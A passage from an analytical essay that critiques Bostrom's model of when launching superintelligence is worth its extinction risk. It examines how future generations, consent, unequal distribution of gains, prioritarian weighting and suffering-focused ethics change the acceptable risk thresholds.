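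With 3 per cent discounting and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, p* would be 11 per cent for a k of 2 and 20 per cent for a k of 10, compared with 25 and 32 per cent before. Bostrom points out that the treatments needn't exist yet. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A person who thinks it fairly likely should wait longer than his main tables suggest, and care more about whether life after superintelligence would be better or only longer.

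### Killing 97 per cent

A footnote in Bostrom's paper says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. One reader objected with this case:

1. Suppose we could kill 97 per cent of people now so that the remaining 3 per cent would live for 1,400 years.
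2. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400), so the simplest model favours doing it.
3. Almost everyone would find this horrifying.
4. The gamble with superintelligence is worse, because after the killing the survivors could have children, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody.

A large k makes the case even more extreme. If the new life is ten times as good, 3 survivors per 1,000 people are enough.

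Bostrom answers that his simplest model only calculates when a launch would raise life expectancy, and doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as diminishing utility. He also thinks that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Even a fair lottery would leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

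The first answer is fair, but the objection also applies to the later models, at lower percentages. If the best policy is to launch at a 21 per cent risk, a one-in-five chance of extinction counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. The distinction between killing and allowing progress may excuse a government that declines to ban AI, but it is a weaker excuse for a company that launches a system it believes has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

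### People who don't exist yet

The fourth step of the objection depends on future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. In the comments on the paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that even people alive today want more than QALYs. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replies that he thinks the implications of the person-affecting view are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view, though he wouldn't defend it as the whole truth. He again sets concern for parents against concern for children, and suggests that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agrees that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has left for possible future work.

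That analysis could change the answer far more than k does. Suppose a successful launch also secures 1,000 years of life for later generations per person now alive, which is about 14 successors with lives of ordinary length. Suppose their years are k times as good as ours, we don't discount them, and waiting doesn't put them at risk. With the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, p* is then:

| Who counts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
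|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 15% | 25% | 32% |
| People alive now and 14 successors each | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Including fourteen generations lowers the acceptable risk about twentyfold, while raising k from 1 to 10 only doubles it. Fourteen generations is still a short future compared with those longtermists usually discuss.

Another commenter objects that the person-affecting view implies that every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but there are many positions in between. For example, a voter can care less about people in the year 3000 than about her own pension and still think human extinction would be a catastrophe.

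In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says he thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000, let alone 20 or 95 per cent. He has no survey to support this, and people could refuse for many reasons besides a low k. Whatever their reasons, he wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban.

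Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In reply to Kulveit, he says that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision whoever makes it. The comparison is weakest here, because a patient can refuse surgery, but a person who votes against superintelligence faces the same risk as everyone else. Even Haggstrom's solid majority would be imposing that risk on billions of people.

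Kulveit also predicts that people will quote the paper loosely, as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom agrees that this is plausible, though he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading leaves out all of the paper's conditions, though Clark mentions in the line below it that a pause near the end might make sense.

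### If survival doesn't bring the gain

In Bostrom's models, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a much longer and better life. People might instead survive and live much as before, perhaps because the system's owners keep the benefits or because ageing is harder to cure than expected.

Suppose a person who survives the launch has only a 10 per cent chance of the new life, and otherwise lives out their present one. With 3 per cent discounting and the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, p* is about 7 per cent when k is 2, down from 25 per cent, and about 22 per cent when k is 10, down from 32 per cent. So k matters more when the gain is uncertain, because a small chance of a better life can be worth a lot only if that life is many times better than the present one.

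Bostrom suggests that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction. But this holds only if the survivors have lives worth living. If failure left people alive for 1,400 years in a state as bad as present life is good, the undiscounted now-or-never limit would fall from above 97 per cent to 49 per cent for a k of 1, 66 per cent for 2 and 91 per cent for 10.

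### Who gets the gain

An average k of 10 could mean that everyone's life becomes ten times as good. It could also mean that a tenth of people have a k of 91 and the rest have a k of 1, since (91 + 9 × 1) ÷ 10 is also 10. Someone who cares only about total well-being would accept the same risk in both cases.

Concentrating the improvement in quality among a few people would hardly make them more willing to launch, because the effect of k on acceptable risk levels off, but it would make everyone else much more cautious. Consider a case where everyone gets the 1,400 years but only a tenth get the improvement in quality. In the timing model with 10 per cent progress a year, that tenth would accept an immediate launch at a risk of up to 34 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at a k of 10. The other nine-tenths would accept only 15 per cent. If they got no extra years either, they would have no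 selfish reason to accept any risk.

An average can also hide lives worse than nothing. If a tenth of people reach 200 and everyone else falls to −10, the average is 20 − 9, or 11. A small group could produce a future like this by using a superintelligence to dominate everyone else. The average k in that future would be higher than the value Bostrom labels large.

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others. He treats this as outside the scope of his paper, which is about when to launch. But the right time to launch depends partly on who gains.

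### Priority to the worst off

He does consider one aspect of distribution, that people differ in how much they have to lose. People who are old, ill or poor risk less from an early launch and could gain more. They may also be unable to wait for a safer one.

In the timing model, with a k of 2, 3 per cent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, a person with 60 years left should favour an immediate launch if the risk is below 21 per cent. A person with five years left should favour one if it is below 64 per cent. Poor health also raises k, because it lowers the baseline.

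Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it. Bostrom's argument from this view is:

1. The worst-off people gain more than others from an early launch.
2. We should give extra weight to their interests.
3. So we should launch sooner than we would if everyone's interests had equal weight.

For example, suppose a tenth of people have five years left and the rest have 60. With equal weights, p* for the whole group is 29 per cent. If the interests of those with five years left count three times as much, p* rises to 39 per cent.

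One objection is that the young have the strongest claim, since they have had the least life. Bostrom replies with the case of two people, aged 10 and 20, who have a disease that will kill both at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the younger one has a stronger claim to it. He thinks the total length of a person's life, or how much of it is left, matters more than how long they have lived so far.

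Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70 years. On this view, the old have little to lose from an early launch and little to gain from more years, but the young could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Prioritarians would then have reason to delay. The case for launching would rest mostly on k, because longer lives would add little. Bostrom rejects this idea. He thinks it seems attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, and he points out that very old patients often want to go on living.

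A more serious weakness is that the first step of his argument assumes the worst off would share in the gain. Suppose a prioritarian values each life by the square root of its well-being, so that gains count for less at higher levels, and that the new life lasts no longer than the present one. If everyone starts at 1 and rises to 10, the value of an average life rises to 3.16, and the now-or-never limit is 68 per cent. If a tenth of people rise to 91 and nobody else gains, the value rises only to 1.85 and the limit is 46 per cent. If that tenth were already the best off, a prioritarian would have even less reason to launch. Priority to the worst off is therefore an argument for haste only when there are good grounds to expect that the worst off will benefit.

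### Agony that bliss can't offset

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. On a moderate version, a unit of agony might count for 100 times as much as a unit of joy, so a large enough k could still make up for some suffering. On a stronger version, no amount of bliss for some people can offset agony for others. This trade differs from accepting a painful operation for the sake of your own later happiness, because a person in agony gets nothing from a stranger's joy.

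Suppose everyone reaches a k of 100 except one person in a million, who lives at −1,000. The average is still about 99.999, but in a world of eight billion people, 8,000 would be in agony. On the stronger view, raising everyone else's k from 100 to 10,000 would not improve that world.

This doesn't automatically count against superintelligence, because the present world also contains agony. If one person in 1,000 is in agony now, and a successful launch reduced that to one in a million, that would be an enormous improvement by any suffering-focused standard. But if the launch also had a 1 per cent chance of a future in which half of all people were in agony, the expected share would be about 0.5 per cent, five times the present one. One commenter on Bostrom's paper, who holds a suffering-focused view, is sympathetic to the claim that civilisation is in bad shape and may need rescuing, but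 thinks this makes a launch even less appealing, because a reckless civilisation seems more likely to produce terrible outcomes.

A well-known objection to the stronger view is that if only suffering counted, a painless end to all life would be better than almost any future, since it would prevent all later agony. Most people find this absurd, and many defenders of suffering-focused views avoid it by also giving weight to people's wish to go on living, or to rules against killing. They can then oppose both a reckless launch and a painless extinction. But they have to say how much agony a person's wish to live can outweigh, and a k measured in pleasure or QALYs doesn't help with that.
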